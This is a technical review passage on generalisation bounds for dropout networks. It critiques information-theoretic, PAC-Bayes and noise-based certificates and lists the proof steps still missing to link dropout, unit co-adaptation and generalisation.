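*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (He, Yu and Goldfeld, 2024) gives a bound for deep networks that does not limit the weights. The bound depends on mutual information, the amount of information the trained weights contain about each training example. Dropout in a layer of N units multiplies the part of this information that comes from the input by 1 − pᴺ, the probability that at least one unit survives. These factors multiply across layers, so the bound shrinks with depth.

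At a drop rate of one half, the factor is 0.75 for a layer of two units and 0.999 for a layer of ten. For 1,000 units, it differs from 1 by about 10⁻³⁰¹. He and colleagues describe an exponential decay with depth, but they base this on the approximation pᴺ ≈ 1 − N(1−p), which holds only when dropout removes nearly every unit. For ten units and p = 0.5, the left side is 0.001 and the right side is −4. The theorem also applies to a network that keeps dropping units when it makes predictions. In layers of practical size, the factor barely lowers the bound, and it depends on the chance of dropping the whole layer, not on the loss of particular partners.

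*A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout* (Dhayalkar, 2025) applies PAC-Bayes theory to the subnetworks of a trained network. The prior is a distribution over masks, such as the uniform distribution. At a drop rate of one half, dropout also samples masks uniformly, so the KL divergence is zero. With 60,000 examples and η = 0.05, the theorem bounds the generalisation gap, averaged over masks, below 0.005 for any weights. This cannot be right, because the bound would also apply to a network that had memorised random labels. PAC-Bayes theory requires a prior over predictors that does not depend on the training data. Although the masks meet this condition, the predictors are subnetworks whose weights were learned from that data.

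Informative bounds for deep networks exist, but most cover networks with random weights or compressed versions of trained networks, according to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025). In *MAGDrop*, Safder and Kim (2025) obtained an informative bound for a dropout-related method that adds Gaussian noise to the weights of the last layer.

They trained a 13-layer convolutional network on half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and froze everything except the last layer. They then used the other half to adjust that layer along only 50 directions in its weight space. The bound on the noisy network's test error was 18.8 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, compared with a measured error of 17.1 per cent. When the noise covered the whole last layer, the KL divergence was about 800 times larger and the bound rose to 44.4 per cent.

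These numbers are meaningful, but they are little evidence about dropout. Most of the network was trained on images that the bound does not use, so the remaining 25,000 images work much like a held-out test set. The method drops no units, and its certificate covers only the noisy version of the network. Without noise, the network's accuracy was 82.3 per cent, slightly below the baseline's 83.7 per cent.

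*Approximation Property of Dropout Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the different problem of how large a network must be to compute a function accurately under most masks. In one simple construction, a network computes a linear function by averaging many copies of one unit, and each copy works only if two independent masks keep it. At a drop rate of one half, 1,107 copies are enough to keep the error below 0.1 with probability 0.95. These results show what dropout networks can represent, but they do not show how well the networks generalise from a sample.

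### Steps without a proof

Four steps are missing between these theorems and the co-adaptation argument.

- **Several layers of dropout.** Arora and colleagues cover dropout in a single hidden layer, and their experiments with deeper networks go beyond the theorem, because the lower layers also learn from the training data. Wei, Kakade and Ma's bounds, which accompany their work on dropout's penalty and noise, cover only linear models with limited weights. A bound for deep networks would have to deal with masks below non-linear layers, where the penalty can be negative.
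- **From the drop rate to the flow.** The theorem of Arora and colleagues takes the total flow as given. They argue that a higher drop rate leads to a smaller flow, and their experiments agree, but they do not prove how much the flow falls for a given data set and drop rate.
- **A comparison with ordinary training.** A lower upper limit on the gap does not prove a smaller gap. Nor does a smaller gap prove a lower test risk. Wager and colleagues come closest to a full comparison, but only for linear classifiers under their topic model, and they too compare upper limits.
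- **Reliance between units.** A theorem would have to define reliance without referring to test error, show that dropout reduces it, and show that networks with little reliance have a smaller generalisation gap.

Low reliance on particular units cannot guarantee a small generalisation gap if the network may be arbitrarily wide. Any network that overfits can be widened by replacing each hidden unit with 100 copies and dividing the copies' outgoing weights by 100. Each unit then has 99 duplicates, so no unit depends on any particular partner, but the network computes the same function, with the same training and test risk. More careful estimates cannot remove this obstacle, so a theorem connecting reliance to generalisation would have to limit the width or treat identical units as one.
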